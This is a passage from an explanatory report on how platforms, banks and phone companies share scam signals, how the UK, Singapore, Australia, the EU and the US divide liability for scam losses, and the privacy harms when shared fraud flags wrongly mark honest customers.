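In the benefits case, a partner sent Meta a few advertising accounts, and Meta's investigators used them to find the rest of the network. Meta removed the network and blocked the outside websites that the network's adverts led to. It then sent those web addresses to its partners, who could block them too. Meta also blocks domains it finds itself, such as those in Taiwan, and shares them with its partners and the Global Signal Exchange. Its reports on these cases do not include the number of sites that other companies then blocked.

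In the pilot, each web address led to the removal of more than 100 accounts on average. That is a strong result from a short list, but accounts are cheap. In the same August report, Meta describes removing about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably to supply scammers later. A network that loses 20,000 accounts can presumably buy more from a stock like that. The web addresses, devices and payment details behind the accounts may be harder to replace.

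More than 50 financial institutions had joined FIRE by December 2025. In August 2026 Meta counted over 95 partners, including those it reaches through the Global Signal Exchange. Because FIRE runs through Meta, its partners depend on Meta to decide what to investigate and what to send back. A bank that wants the same help from another platform needs a separate arrangement.

### A live query between bank and phone company: Scam Signal

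Sharing web addresses does little to stop a fraudster who talks a victim through a payment. *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud* (2024), from the mobile operators' association GSMA, announced Scam Signal, a tool for such cases that GSMA developed with British phone companies and UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

Suppose that a customer of Harbour Bank, the invented bank from the previous section, tries to send £8,000 to a new payee at 2:10 p.m. Before it releases the money, the bank's fraud software sends a query about the customer's phone number to the customer's mobile operator. Telefónica's *Scam Signal API*, a sales presentation, lists the four items in the reply:

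- whether a call is in progress
- whether the customer made or received the call
- how long the call has lasted
- when it started

Here the reply shows an incoming call that began at 1:29 and has not ended. Telefónica notes that scam calls often last more than 25 minutes and that the fraudster usually places them. The bank therefore holds the payment and asks the customer whether somebody on the phone is giving them instructions. The reply does not include the caller's identity or what the caller is saying, but it does tell the bank something about the customer's private calls, for honest payments as well as fraudulent ones.

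By December 2025, the tool was live on three of the four main British networks, which together serve 85% of mobile users, according to GSMA's *Scam Signal API* (2025). Banks access it through JT, a phone company based in Jersey, and through fraud software from FICO. The tool deals with a small but expensive part of the problem. In 2024, scams that began by phone or text made up 16% of authorised payment scams but 36% of the £450.7 million lost, or roughly £160 million, according to UK Finance figures cited by GSMA. Scams that began online made up 70% of cases and 29% of losses.

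Telefónica also states that over 70% of authorised payment scams take place while the victim is on a call. That is hard to reconcile with the 16% figure unless most online scams move to the phone before the victim pays, or Telefónica is counting only phone scams. If online scams do move to the phone, many of the calls probably go through apps such as WhatsApp, which a mobile operator sees only as internet traffic, so its reply to the bank would show no call.

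Canadian companies have started by sharing confirmed fraud cases. Telecompaper's *Canadian telcos, financial firms launch shared fraud intelligence exchange* reports that Bell, Rogers, Telus and six financial institutions, including RBC, Scotiabank and BMO, joined the Cross-Sector Anti-Fraud Exchange (CSAFE) at its launch. EnStream, which built the exchange, first ran a pilot with Rogers and the bank CIBC. Limiting the exchange to confirmed fraud should reduce false positives, but someone has usually lost money by the time a case is confirmed, so sharing it helps later targets.

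### Public hubs and joint teams

Companies can block and freeze accounts, but they cannot search buildings or arrest people. Public hubs bring in agencies that can. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in 2023 within the country's competition and consumer regulator, collects reports and forms temporary teams of officials and companies that each work on one type of scam. ThaiCERT's *Meta and 11 Countries Dismantle Southeast Asian Scam Network* (2026) describes Britain's planned Online Crime Centre, which would use AI to detect patterns of fraud and chatbots to get information from scammers.

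Stop Scams UK, whose members include banks, phone companies and technology firms, became an official industry gateway to the new centre, according to its *2025-26* summary of highlights. The group already runs its own exchanges. Its members sent technology platforms details of 26,000 mule accounts so the platforms could block any that were doing harm. Meta analyses mule account data from members and returns new signals every day. Members also shared 2.5 million records of blocked SIM cards, which led to action on 5,000 accounts, or one for every 500 records.

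A US case shows how a hub can help before anyone has lost money. The National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, a non-profit that assembles evidence for law enforcement, gave Meta a list of email addresses linked to fraud. Meta traced them to over 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, mostly from Ghana and Nigeria, that were targeting West Africans abroad. The accounts mostly did only preparatory work on Meta's platforms, since the operators planned to move people to outside websites and private chats. Without the email addresses, Meta would have had much less reason to remove the accounts.

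The largest joint operation took place in May 2026 under the US Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force, with the Royal Thai Police. Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase froze more than $3 million. SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits that scam compounds relied on. The Thai police made 63 arrests. The second such operation, which Meta reported in March, had led to 150,000 disabled accounts and 21 arrests.

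Meta writes that disruption "rarely eliminates" a threat, and it sees signs that scam centres are moving from Southeast Asia to other regions. Joint operations may still be worthwhile because they make the business more expensive to run, even if the same people later reappear elsewhere.

### How far sharing has spread

Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, summarises the largest survey of such systems, which covered 37 platforms on six continents. Nick Maxwell runs the Future of Financial Intelligence Sharing programme at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud detection software to banks, sponsored the survey and, according to the software company Salv, was also one of the platforms covered.

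About 91% of the platforms rated cross-border sharing as very important or essential, which is unsurprising from organisations whose business is sharing, but few of them do it. They most often reported no significant cooperation with foreign anti-scam platforms. According to Salv, only two of the 37 pass personal data across borders: its own Salv Bridge and NFCERT, a Nordic banking hub. Salv also cites a finding that criminals who lose an account at one bank try to open one at another after a median of nine days, so a warning that takes two weeks would arrive too late in more than half of cases.

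Maxwell gives three reasons for the shortage of cross-border sharing. The law is often unclear about how companies may send personal data abroad, countries classify fraud and format data differently, and no international body is in charge of setting standards.

Maxwell also reports that AI model developers belong to none of the surveyed platforms. He presumably means companies whose main business is AI, because Google and Meta build AI models and are members of the Global Signal Exchange, which his survey presents as an example for others. Still, a developer that closes an account because someone used it to write scam scripts has no established way to warn the banks and phone companies that the same fraudster may be using.

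*Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence*, from the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, maps 12 private exchanges that were operating in the United States in November 2025. They include FIRE, the Global Signal Exchange and the traceback system that led investigators to Lingo after the New Hampshire calls. Only four of the 12 work across several industries. The exchanges described their own services, and the Aspen Institute's funders included Zelle and Plaid, whose exchanges are among the 12.

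Aspen's interviewees said, however, that some companies join the exchanges, get legal approval for the agreements, often pay for access, and then neither contribute data nor answer requests. Aspen treats this as a claim that needs further research. It found that legal worries keep other companies from joining. It also found no standard way to measure whether an exchange works, so a company has little basis for choosing between them.

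### The Industry Accord

Eleven companies signed the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026) on 16 March 2026 at a United Nations fraud summit in Vienna. Courington (2026), in *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud*, lists them as Adobe, Amazon, Google, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn (owned by Microsoft), Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. OpenAI is the only one whose main business is AI models. No bank or phone company signed. Apple and TikTok were also missing, according to The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord*.

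The signatories made commitments under four headings:

- **Prevention:** use technical measures to detect scams, ban scams in their terms of use and enforce the ban, and promote identity checks in proportion to the risk.
- **Cooperation:** share best practices and other information where the law allows, and give law enforcement a way to report suspected scams.
- **Resilience:** adopt good security practices, respond quickly to new kinds of scam, and protect privacy and free expression while doing so.
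- **Public awareness:** help to educate people and give users clear ways to report scams.

The Accord provides no way to enforce these commitments. It sets no deadlines or targets, requires no reports, and has no penalty for a company that does nothing. The signatories promise to act in line with their own policies, and one of the commitments on cooperation is only to "explore pathways" for sharing methods. A regulator might conceivably treat a broken public promise as misleading, but promises this loose are hard to break. The Accord mentions the Global Signal Exchange only as one example of where sharing might happen, although The Next Web wrote that the companies would feed signals into it and draw from it.

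The Accord's signatories state that payment services should face stricter authorisation checks than services for communication or social contact, which would put more of the burden on banks. They also ask governments to fund anti-scam work, make privacy, fraud and competition laws consistent, and protect companies from "undue" liability when they act in good faith. Banks that already refund victims might reasonably see this as platforms asking for protection while shifting the work to others.

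The Accord also covers only schemes to obtain money or personal information. The New Hampshire robocall was not meant to obtain either, so the Accord would not have covered it. Meta handles political deception separately and publishes technical details of the influence operations it removes so that other researchers can use them.

The UK government's *Operationalising a Global Public-Private Partnership on Fraud* is a parallel declaration by ten countries, including the United States, Australia, Canada and Singapore. Meta, Google, Amazon, Match Group, the phone company Virgin Media O2 and the International Banking Federation joined them. It therefore includes banks and phone companies, at least through representatives, and the organisations commit to reasonable know-your-customer checks. As in the Accord, most of the other commitments are only to "endeavour" or "seek to" act, and there are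 no penalties.

### Pledges and deeds

In Commsrisk's *UK Body Announces Fraud Info Sharing Pilots*, Eric Priezkalns, who runs the site, criticized an earlier statement in which 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Barclays and BT, backed Stop Scams UK's sharing pilots. He complained that the companies did not explain what they would do, who would pay or how much. He also thought that earlier pilots had produced little public evidence, and that companies should measure fraud properly before congratulating themselves.

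The companies now have some evidence to cite, although some of their figures have little to do with sharing. Meta removed over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but it could have done that without help. The 185 web addresses in the FIRE pilot, the mule accounts that Stop Scams UK's members passed to platforms and the joint operation of May 2026 are better evidence, because in each case one organisation acted on information from another. Priezkalns's complaint that nobody would say what the work involved is therefore weaker now. His complaint about measurement still applies, since nearly all the published figures come from the companies or groups concerned, and most count removals rather than money saved.

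It is also hard to credit the Accord with any of this. FIRE and the Global Signal Exchange existed well before March 2026, and Adobe's *Building consumer trust by joining the Industry Accord* describes the agreement as connecting existing work. Of the four companies whose actions Meta singled out in the May operation, Meta and Microsoft had signed the Accord, while Coinbase and SpaceX had not. Google promised to share more through the exchange in 2026 and to publish guides on data sharing, which outsiders can at least check. The Accord does not require signatories to publish what they share, so Pinterest or Match Group could have shared anywhere from zero to millions of signals since March.

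## The case for making companies pay for the scams they carry

A company that ignores a signal shared through a voluntary exchange pays nothing, and the victim usually bears the loss. Consumer groups, banks and several governments therefore want companies to bear more of the losses. The British consumer group Which? made this argument about banks in a formal complaint in 2016, saying they had too little reason to stop transfers that fraudsters had tricked customers into making, because the customers lost the money. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator later adopted the same reasoning, and expects compulsory refunds to give firms "strong financial incentives" to improve their controls.

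Banks support this principle most strongly when it also covers platforms and phone companies. Since 2023, the political argument has mostly been about whether to include them.

### Banks against platforms and phone companies

UK Finance made the British banks' case in its 2026 annual fraud report. Two-thirds of authorised payment scams begin on technology platforms, and the platforms profit from them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). A platform keeps the fee for a fraudster's advert, while the victim's bank has to refund the victim.

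The two-thirds figure is based on the number of scams, which is a poor guide to how companies should split the cost. In UK Finance's 2024 figures, far fewer scams began by phone or text than online, but victims lost more money to them in total. Splitting the cost by money lost would therefore charge phone companies more than platforms.

Banks elsewhere in Europe make a similar complaint. Alexandra Maniati of the European Banking Federation argues in International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) that fraud usually starts with an advert, a false website, a text or a call, yet most legal duties and costs fall on the bank at the end of the chain. The duties do fall mainly on banks, but the article cites official figures showing that customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area in 2024.

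Platforms and phone companies reply that they cannot see the payment. Bauer, Dugo and Pandya (2024) object in *Shared Liability*, a Brussels think tank paper, that shared liability would make companies outside finance police transactions they have no technical control over. In *EU Payments Services Regulation* (2024), EuroISPA, an association of European internet providers, asked lawmakers to delete the liability article and strengthen cooperation instead. Finextra's *MEP amendments to PSR APP fraud liability regime 'undermine effective fraud prevention'* reported a similar critique that CCIA Europe, a technology trade body, worked on with the consultancy Copenhagen Economics.

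This reply is strong for an encrypted chat or an ordinary phone call, where the company knows little about what passes between the two people, but much weaker for a paid advert. The platform takes the advertiser's money, reviews the advert and decides whether to show it, and it can find out that an "investment firm" has no licence without seeing a bank transfer.

Opponents also point out that the bank has the last chance to stop the money. By then, however, the victim believes the story, and fraudsters often coach victims on what to tell the bank, so even the right question may get a rehearsed answer.

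Customers could also make false claims, for example by sending £5,000 to a friend, reporting a scam and sharing the refund. Honest customers may take less care if they expect their money back. A company that pays for every scam it misses, but nothing for the honest payments or adverts it blocks, has a reason to block too many. Lawmakers wrote much of the detail in the four regimes below to deal with these problems.

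### United Kingdom: banks refund and split the cost

Britain puts the whole cost on banks and other payment firms. The refund scheme, which Parliament ordered in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, took effect on 7 October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) compiles the rules.

When a customer reports a scam, the customer's bank must notify the receiving bank within two hours and consider any evidence the receiving bank offers. The customer's bank alone decides whether the claim qualifies. It normally has five business days to pay, although it can pause that deadline in some circumstances. The receiving bank must then pay the customer's bank half of the refund. This gives the receiving bank a reason to vet new account holders more carefully, since it would otherwise lose nothing when one of them is a money mule.

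Several limits apply:

- The bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim.
- The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim.
- The bank may reject claims that arrive more than 13 months after the last payment.
- It may refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent, but it cannot use the negligence exception or the excess against vulnerable customers.

The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and charities. It covers payments within the UK over Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large transfers. It does not cover international payments, disputes with a genuine trader over poor goods, or cases in which the victim moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and pays the fraudster from there.

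The Payment Systems Regulator first set the cap on refunds at £415,000, the most that the Financial Ombudsman could award. Payment firms warned that refunds this large could threaten their solvency and deter investors, and the regulator weighed those concerns in its *Faster Payments APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2024) before settling on £85,000. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of claims. It covers a smaller share of the money because the claims above it are the largest, and someone who loses a house deposit of £150,000 gets back little more than half.

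British platforms and phone companies owe victims nothing under this scheme. In 2024 newspapers reported that the government planned to make technology companies repay victims, but a law firm's commentary on Mondaq noted that nothing had come of it. The Payment Systems Regulator proposed instead to publish data on which companies' services fraudsters use most often to reach victims. Decision Marketing's *New rules to force mobile networks to block scammers* describes Ofcom's 2026 rules, which require mobile networks to collect reports of scam messages, block those with known malicious links or numbers, and limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. Networks are accountable to Ofcom for following these rules, but banks still pay for the refunds.

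### Singapore: whoever missed a duty pays

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect on 16 December 2024. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which supervises phone companies, issued it as a set of guidelines. It applies to scams like the one that hit OCBC's customers in 2021 and 2022, in which a message appears to come from a bank, government agency or other real organisation, the victim enters login details on a fake website, and the fraudster uses them to take the money.

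When somebody activates a security token on a new device, banks and large e-wallet providers must block high-risk actions, such as adding payees or raising limits, for 12 hours. They must send immediate alerts about activations, high-risk actions and outgoing payments, and let customers report fraud and freeze their own accounts at any hour. Since June 2025 they have also had to watch for fraudsters rapidly draining an account. Phone companies must block texts with sender names that do not come through authorised aggregators, and scan all texts for known malicious links.

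If the bank missed a duty, it pays the whole loss, because it looks after the customer's money. If the bank met its duties but the phone company did not, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss but can still complain to a dispute body or go to court. There is no fixed cap.

The framework excludes authorised payment scams, in which the victim makes the transfer. This is a large gap because most scam victims in Singapore send the money themselves. The framework also excludes platforms, which Singapore regulates under the Online Criminal Harms Act. The act allows the authorities to impose duties on platforms and seek fines.

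### Australia: duties for three kinds of company

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, goes furthest in treating banks, phone companies and platforms alike. All three must take reasonable steps against scams, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) explains. Their duties cover governance, prevention, detection, reporting, disruption and response. Codes for each sector will set out what these duties require in practice.

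According to HSF Kramer (2026), the government brought parts of the three sectors under the law on 23 May 2026. It published draft rules and codes five days later. The financial regulator, ASIC, gives the timetable on its page *Scams Prevention Framework*. Companies had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free dispute service, by 1 September 2026. Most of the duties begin on 31 March 2027, and the rest should follow by the end of that year, so as of December 2026 victims cannot yet rely on them. The National Anti-Scam Centre put Australians' reported losses at A$2.18 billion in 2025, before any of the duties applied.

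The law does not guarantee a refund. A victim must first complain to the company and can then go to AFCA, which will handle complaints against all three kinds of company. The victim can also sue for damages. A company that breaches its duties faces civil penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

The government has proposed an exception for small claims in its paper on how companies should handle complaints. Victims with verified losses below A$3,000 would receive automatic compensation without a full investigation (Baker McKenzie, 2026). This makes sense because investigating which of three companies failed could cost more than the refund.

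The Australian Banking Association welcomed the plan to hold platforms and phone companies to account, including possible redress for customers. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion piece in Independent Australia, criticises the country for leaving many victims with the loss while other countries have introduced refunds. The criticism is fair for large losses, because victims will have to show, or persuade AFCA, that a company fell short, and they know much less than the company about what its systems did during the scam.

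### European Union: refunds for fake bank messages

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is nearly law. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the text by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The European Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December. The final vote is listed for 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so victims could not use it before autumn 2028.

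Article 59 of the text that the Council of the EU (2026) published contains a narrow refund rule. It protects consumers manipulated by a fraudster who posed as their own bank through a channel that appears to belong to that bank, such as its phone number or text-message name. The consumer must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. Within 15 business days of getting the notice and police report, the bank must either refund the full amount, with no cap or excess, or explain its refusal. The bank can refuse if it proves that the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

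Someone who pays a false investment adviser, police officer or relative has no claim under Article 59. Other articles may still help, because they depend on what the banks did and apply whatever story the fraudster told:

- A bank that has objective reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment. If it doesn't, the customer bears no loss.
- A receiving bank with clear and incontrovertible reasons to suspect fraud must send the money back. If it doesn't, the customer again bears no loss.
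- Both banks must run fraud monitoring on the payment. If the customer's bank cannot show that both did, it must refund the customer.

These rules do not make banks responsible for every unusual payment. Under the regulation, an unusual payment is not by itself an objective reason to suspect fraud. This should discourage banks from blocking too many legitimate payments, but it also gives them an easy defence.

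**When a platform must repay the bank.** Article 78 allows a bank that has refunded a customer to recover the money from a platform if the platform hosted illegal content that led to the payment and has lost its protection under the EU's Digital Services Act. That law protects companies that store other people's content as long as they don't know about the illegal content or about facts that make it obvious, or if they remove it quickly once they find out. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* gives a simpler version, in which a platform is liable if someone informs it of fraudulent content and it fails to remove it.

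Banks must report the fraudulent content they find to the platforms. If Harbour Bank, the invented bank from earlier sections, reports a false advert on Monday and the platform leaves it up, the platform may owe the bank for customers who fall for it on Thursday. The platform owes nothing for customers who fell for it on Sunday, before the report, unless it already knew about the advert some other way. This gives platforms a strong reason to act on reports and a weaker reason to look for scams that nobody has reported. A separate article partly fills this gap by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, make best efforts to check it, and refuse the advert if they don't receive it.

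The repayment right also covers only refunds that the bank must make for unauthorised payments or bank impersonation. If a platform ignores ten reports about a false investment adviser and a customer then transfers money to the adviser, the bank usually owes no refund under Article 59, so the platform has nothing to repay.

Phone companies and email providers face lighter duties than platforms. They must take appropriate measures against impersonation, including false caller numbers and email addresses, and set up a channel for exchanging information with payment firms, but the repayment clause for platforms does not mention them. CCIA Europe complained that the deal "sides with Big Banks and Telcos", as Finextra reported, and it has a point about the telecoms. The Commission must report within five years on whether these duties work and whether it needs to propose more.

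Existing EU law is stricter with banks over theft than the new regulation will be. On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in the case of a Polish customer who had entered her login details on a false bank website. The court's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment at once, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, and may try to recover the money from the customer later. Under the new regulation, a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence can hold back the refund and investigate for 15 business days. The regulation will give victims of a fake bank call a refund, but some victims of stolen passwords will lose the right to an immediate one.

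### Proposals in the United States

US federal law makes banks refund electronic transfers that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but not transfers that a fraudster talks the customer into making. In 2024 Democrats in Congress introduced the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, which would have extended refunds to these transfers and split the cost between the sending and receiving institutions. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the operator of the payment network Zelle and three large banks over fraud in December 2024, then dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general filed a similar suit against the operator that August. Platforms are harder to hold liable, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most claims over content that others supply. The SCAM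 Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2026, would require platforms to verify advertisers. Regulators would enforce that duty, but platforms would not have to refund victims.

### One scam under four regimes

Suppose a customer of Harbour Bank sees an advert on a social platform that seems to come from the bank and offers a savings account. She leaves her phone number. The next day a text arrives under the bank's name, in the same thread as its real messages, with details of where to send her deposit. She logs in and transfers the equivalent of £10,000 to a mule account at another bank in the same country. She discovers the fraud that evening and tells her bank and the police. She was not grossly negligent, and nobody had reported the advert.

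| Regime | Who pays | A fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Harbour Bank refunds £9,900 if it deducts the full excess, and the receiving bank repays it £4,950. The customer loses £100. | She sent the money through her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange. She would then get nothing under the scheme. |
| Singapore | The customer bears the whole loss, because she made the transfer. | The text led to a false bank page, and the fraudster used her login details to take the money. The first company in line to have missed a duty would then pay everything. |
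| Australia, once the duties begin | Nobody pays automatically. The bank, phone company or platform may owe compensation if it failed to meet its duties. | She lost less than A$3,000. Under the proposal she would receive automatic compensation. |
| EU, once the regulation applies | Harbour Bank refunds the full £10,000. | The platform knew about the advert and left it up. It would then have to repay Harbour Bank. |

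If the sender had used the name of an invented investment firm instead, the British banks would still split the refund. In the EU, she would have no claim under Article 59 and would get her money back only if a bank had failed in its other duties, such as monitoring the payment or stopping one it had good reason to suspect. The banks would have to prove that they had met those duties.

If the fraudster had used stolen login details, the payment would be unauthorised and the case would fall within Singapore's framework. In Britain and the EU, older rules on theft would then apply, and the customer's own bank would normally have to refund her. In Singapore she would still bear the full loss if the bank and phone company had both met their duties.

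A platform that sold a scam advert pays nothing towards the victim's loss in Britain or Singapore, and pays in the EU only if it already knew about the scam. Australia is the only one of the four that could make the platform compensate the customer directly, because platforms there must prevent and detect scams as well as respond to reports. None of the four regimes makes an AI developer pay for the loss when its tool wrote the scam advert or text message.

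### Paying for losses and paying for missed duties

British banks pay refunds even when they have followed every rule. Each extra scam costs them money, so they have a reason to try anything that would prevent one, including measures that no regulator has thought of. That may partly explain their interest in Scam Signal, which lets a bank check whether a customer is on a long phone call. A bank could also save money by rejecting more claims for gross negligence, closing the accounts of customers who seem likely to fall for scams, or delaying legitimate payments. The EU's decision to put the burden of proof on the bank addresses the first of these but does little about the others.

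A company fined for skipping a required step, by contrast, pays the government, whether or not anybody lost money. Lingo's $1 million settlement over the New Hampshire robocall is an example. This kind of penalty gives a company a reason to carry out the required steps and keep records that prove it, but no financial reason to do more. If fraudsters move to a method that the rules do not mention, the company can meet all its duties while losses rise.

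Refunds and fines also differ in size and certainty. Refund claims arrive one at a time, and victims have a strong reason to make them. Fines can be very large, but a regulator first has to discover the failure and decide to act. The EU text requires each member country to allow fines of at least 10% of a company's annual turnover for breaches such as missing the refund deadline, and Australia's A$50 million limit is far larger than an ordinary scam loss. But fines deter little if regulators don't impose them, as the lenient treatment of careless call signing in the United States suggests.

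In Singapore, a company pays an amount based on the victim's loss, but only if it missed a duty on a published list. This answers the complaint that companies shouldn't pay for what they cannot control, though, like a fine, it gives banks and phone companies a reason to do only what the list requires. Australia's requirement to take "reasonable steps" is harder to treat as a checklist, because what is reasonable can change as scams do. Companies dislike that uncertainty, and the codes meant to reduce it may turn the duty back into a list.

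Refunds do not address political deception. The voters who heard the false Biden call lost no money, so refund rules alone would have given Lingo no reason to check its customer.

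## The case for limiting what is shared about people

A bank that has to refund scam victims saves money when it closes a suspicious account, and it loses very little if the account belonged to an honest customer. Data protection regulators and civil liberties groups worry mainly about that customer. They accept that fraud does serious harm, but they want companies to share less about individuals, on stricter conditions, and to give people a way to discover and correct a false accusation.

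The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, objected to the data sharing proposed in a money-laundering bill. The bill would have let banks pool reports of suspicious transactions and the information they collect when checking customers. In a letter to EU lawmakers, the EDPB (2023) warned of "mass surveillance by private entities" and "black-listing and exclusion from financial services". It argued that fighting crime is a public task, and that people are safer when details of suspected offences stay with public authorities. It also complained that nobody had assessed whether the sharing would work. In an earlier letter, the EDPB (2022) pointed out that such data allow intimate inferences about people. Payments to a church or a political party are one example.

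*Money laundering and terrorist financing*, a summary by the French regulator CNIL, adds that sharing multiplies the risk for people whom a company wrongly suspects. When banks share a mistaken suspicion, the customer can lose all their accounts instead of just one.

The Board was writing about money laundering, where banks search large amounts of ordinary data for odd patterns and there is often no victim to complain. A scam report usually identifies a victim and a payment, so the suspicion is firmer and the surveillance objection is weaker. The objection that people may be wrongly flagged applies equally to scams. The EU's 2024 money-laundering regulation permits sharing partnerships anyway, but members must first notify their supervisors and carry out a data protection impact assessment.

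The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two consumer groups told the FCC that phone companies also mislabel or block calls people want, such as appointment reminders, because careless providers carry them alongside illegal calls. According to EPIC (2023), they proposed telling honest callers which providers carry the illegal calls, so that those callers can switch. This would mean sharing more information about companies, but not about individuals.

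### How a wrong flag spreads

Cifas, the British fraud prevention service, runs the National Fraud Database. A member that concludes a customer has committed fraud can put a marker against the customer's name, and other members see it when that person applies for an account, a loan or a phone contract.

In *DRN-5971166* (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles British banking disputes, considered the case of a woman it calls Ms A. She opened an account with the online bank Monzo in September 2023. The following April, another bank reported payments of £1,825 into the account as fraudulent. When Monzo asked about them, the replies focused on changing the PIN and switching off facial recognition, and described the money as a gift from a friend. On 28 April, Ms A told Monzo that she had lost her phone and feared someone was trying to get into her accounts. Monzo did not believe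 her, closed the account and placed a marker.

Ms A learned of the marker only after other providers had closed her accounts and she could not open new ones. Monzo later noticed that someone had used the device from another country while trying to change the PIN. The bank accepted that it would not have placed the marker if it had looked into this in April. The marker had stayed on her record for seven months. The ombudsman awarded her £500 but nothing for her failed credit applications, because nobody has a right to credit.

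Cifas's rules require "clear, relevant and rigorous" evidence that the customer took part in a fraud, and the customer should have a chance to explain. Members don't always follow these rules. Quinn (2026), in *DRN 6164429*, told the bank Zopa to remove a marker and found that it had never asked the customer for his side. The customer got no compensation because he had supplied too little evidence of the harm. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6003168*, the payment firm Think Money had to pay £250 for wrongly adding a customer to the Cifas database.

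It is hard to establish how often this happens. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for Which?, reports that the ombudsman received 1,155 complaints mentioning Cifas and upheld 31%, or roughly 360. Cifas replied that this is tiny beside the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022, and the upheld complaints do equal less than 0.1% of that total. But members do not have to tell people about a marker, so many of those affected may never have complained. The 31% is also unreliable as an error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. The number of markers is also rising. Gherson's *What is Fraudscape 2026, what does it tell us about increasing fraud* reports that members recorded more than 206,000 cases of customers misusing an account or other product in 2025, up 43% in a year. Gherson is a law firm that people approach to challenge markers, so it has an interest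 in the subject.

Thailand's account freezes show how spreading suspicion automatically from one account to another can harm innocent people. In September 2025 the authorities there were flagging about 10,000 accounts a week. Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025) explains that the freezes extended to accounts that had received transfers from mule accounts. A food stall could therefore lose access to its takings because one customer was a mule. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact* (2025) reports that of 100 complaints to a hotline, only 11 had led to an immediate release. The central bank then promised to check cases within hours. In January 2026 it attributed unusually large cash withdrawals the previous September to fear of the freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in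 September 2025* (2026).

### Why a good test still marks mostly honest people

Mule accounts are rare, so even an accurate test flags mostly honest people. Suppose a country has 10 million bank accounts, of which 10,000 are mule accounts, and a test catches 90% of the mule accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9,000 mule accounts and 99,900 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be mule accounts.

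Suppose that the banks require a second test of the same quality before they mark an account. If its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it also flags 8,100 of the 9,000 mules and only 999 of the 99,900 honest accounts that the first test flagged. The banks then mark 9,099 accounts, of which 89% are mules, but they miss 1,900 mules instead of 1,000.

The two tests are independent if an honest customer flagged by the first is no more likely than any other honest customer to fail the second. Real tests rarely meet this condition. The table shows what happens as the second test repeats more of the first one's mistakes while still confirming 90% of the mules.

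| Share of the first test's false positives that the second test repeats | Mules marked | Honest accounts marked | Share of marked accounts that are mules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 8,100 | 999 | 89% |
| 10% | 8,100 | 9,990 | 45% |
| 50% | 8,100 | 49,950 | 14% |

Different fraud tests make the same mistakes partly because they flag the same unusual behaviour. Tim Thomas, a lawyer whom Lipson interviewed, described Nigerian business clients who receive legitimate funds through acquaintances because sterling is hard to obtain. Any bank's software is likely to flag that pattern, so a second bank's alarm adds little evidence of fraud. Thomas called some of the banks' conduct racial profiling. His firm represents people in these disputes, so he mostly sees cases that went wrong.

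The problem is worse when banks copy each other's judgements. If three banks turn a customer away because of the same marker, their refusals rest on a single judgement, which may have been Monzo's about a lost phone. A fourth bank could easily mistake the three refusals for independent confirmation.

A second test is therefore most useful when it comes from another layer, such as a phone company or a platform. Which? similarly argued that banks may rely too heavily on Cifas data because platforms and phone companies supply so little. Some extra sharing could protect honest customers, and the banks in the example would have to ask about only the 108,900 accounts that failed the first test, about 1% of the total.

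### Signals about infrastructure and signals about people

The cost of a wrong flag depends heavily on what the signal identifies.

| Signal | Whom it points to | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Web address of a fake page | Often nobody, sometimes the owner of a hacked site | A real business loses visitors |
| Internet (IP) address | A server, a household, or many phone users at once | A block hits everyone who shares it |
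| Phone number | Whoever holds it now | An honest person's calls go unanswered |
| Bank account number | One customer, who may be a fraudster, a recruited mule or a victim | The customer cannot reach their wages |
| Name and date of birth | One person, at every company | Companies refuse the person for years |
| Record of calls | The customer and everyone they talk to | It exposes private life even when nobody makes a mistake |

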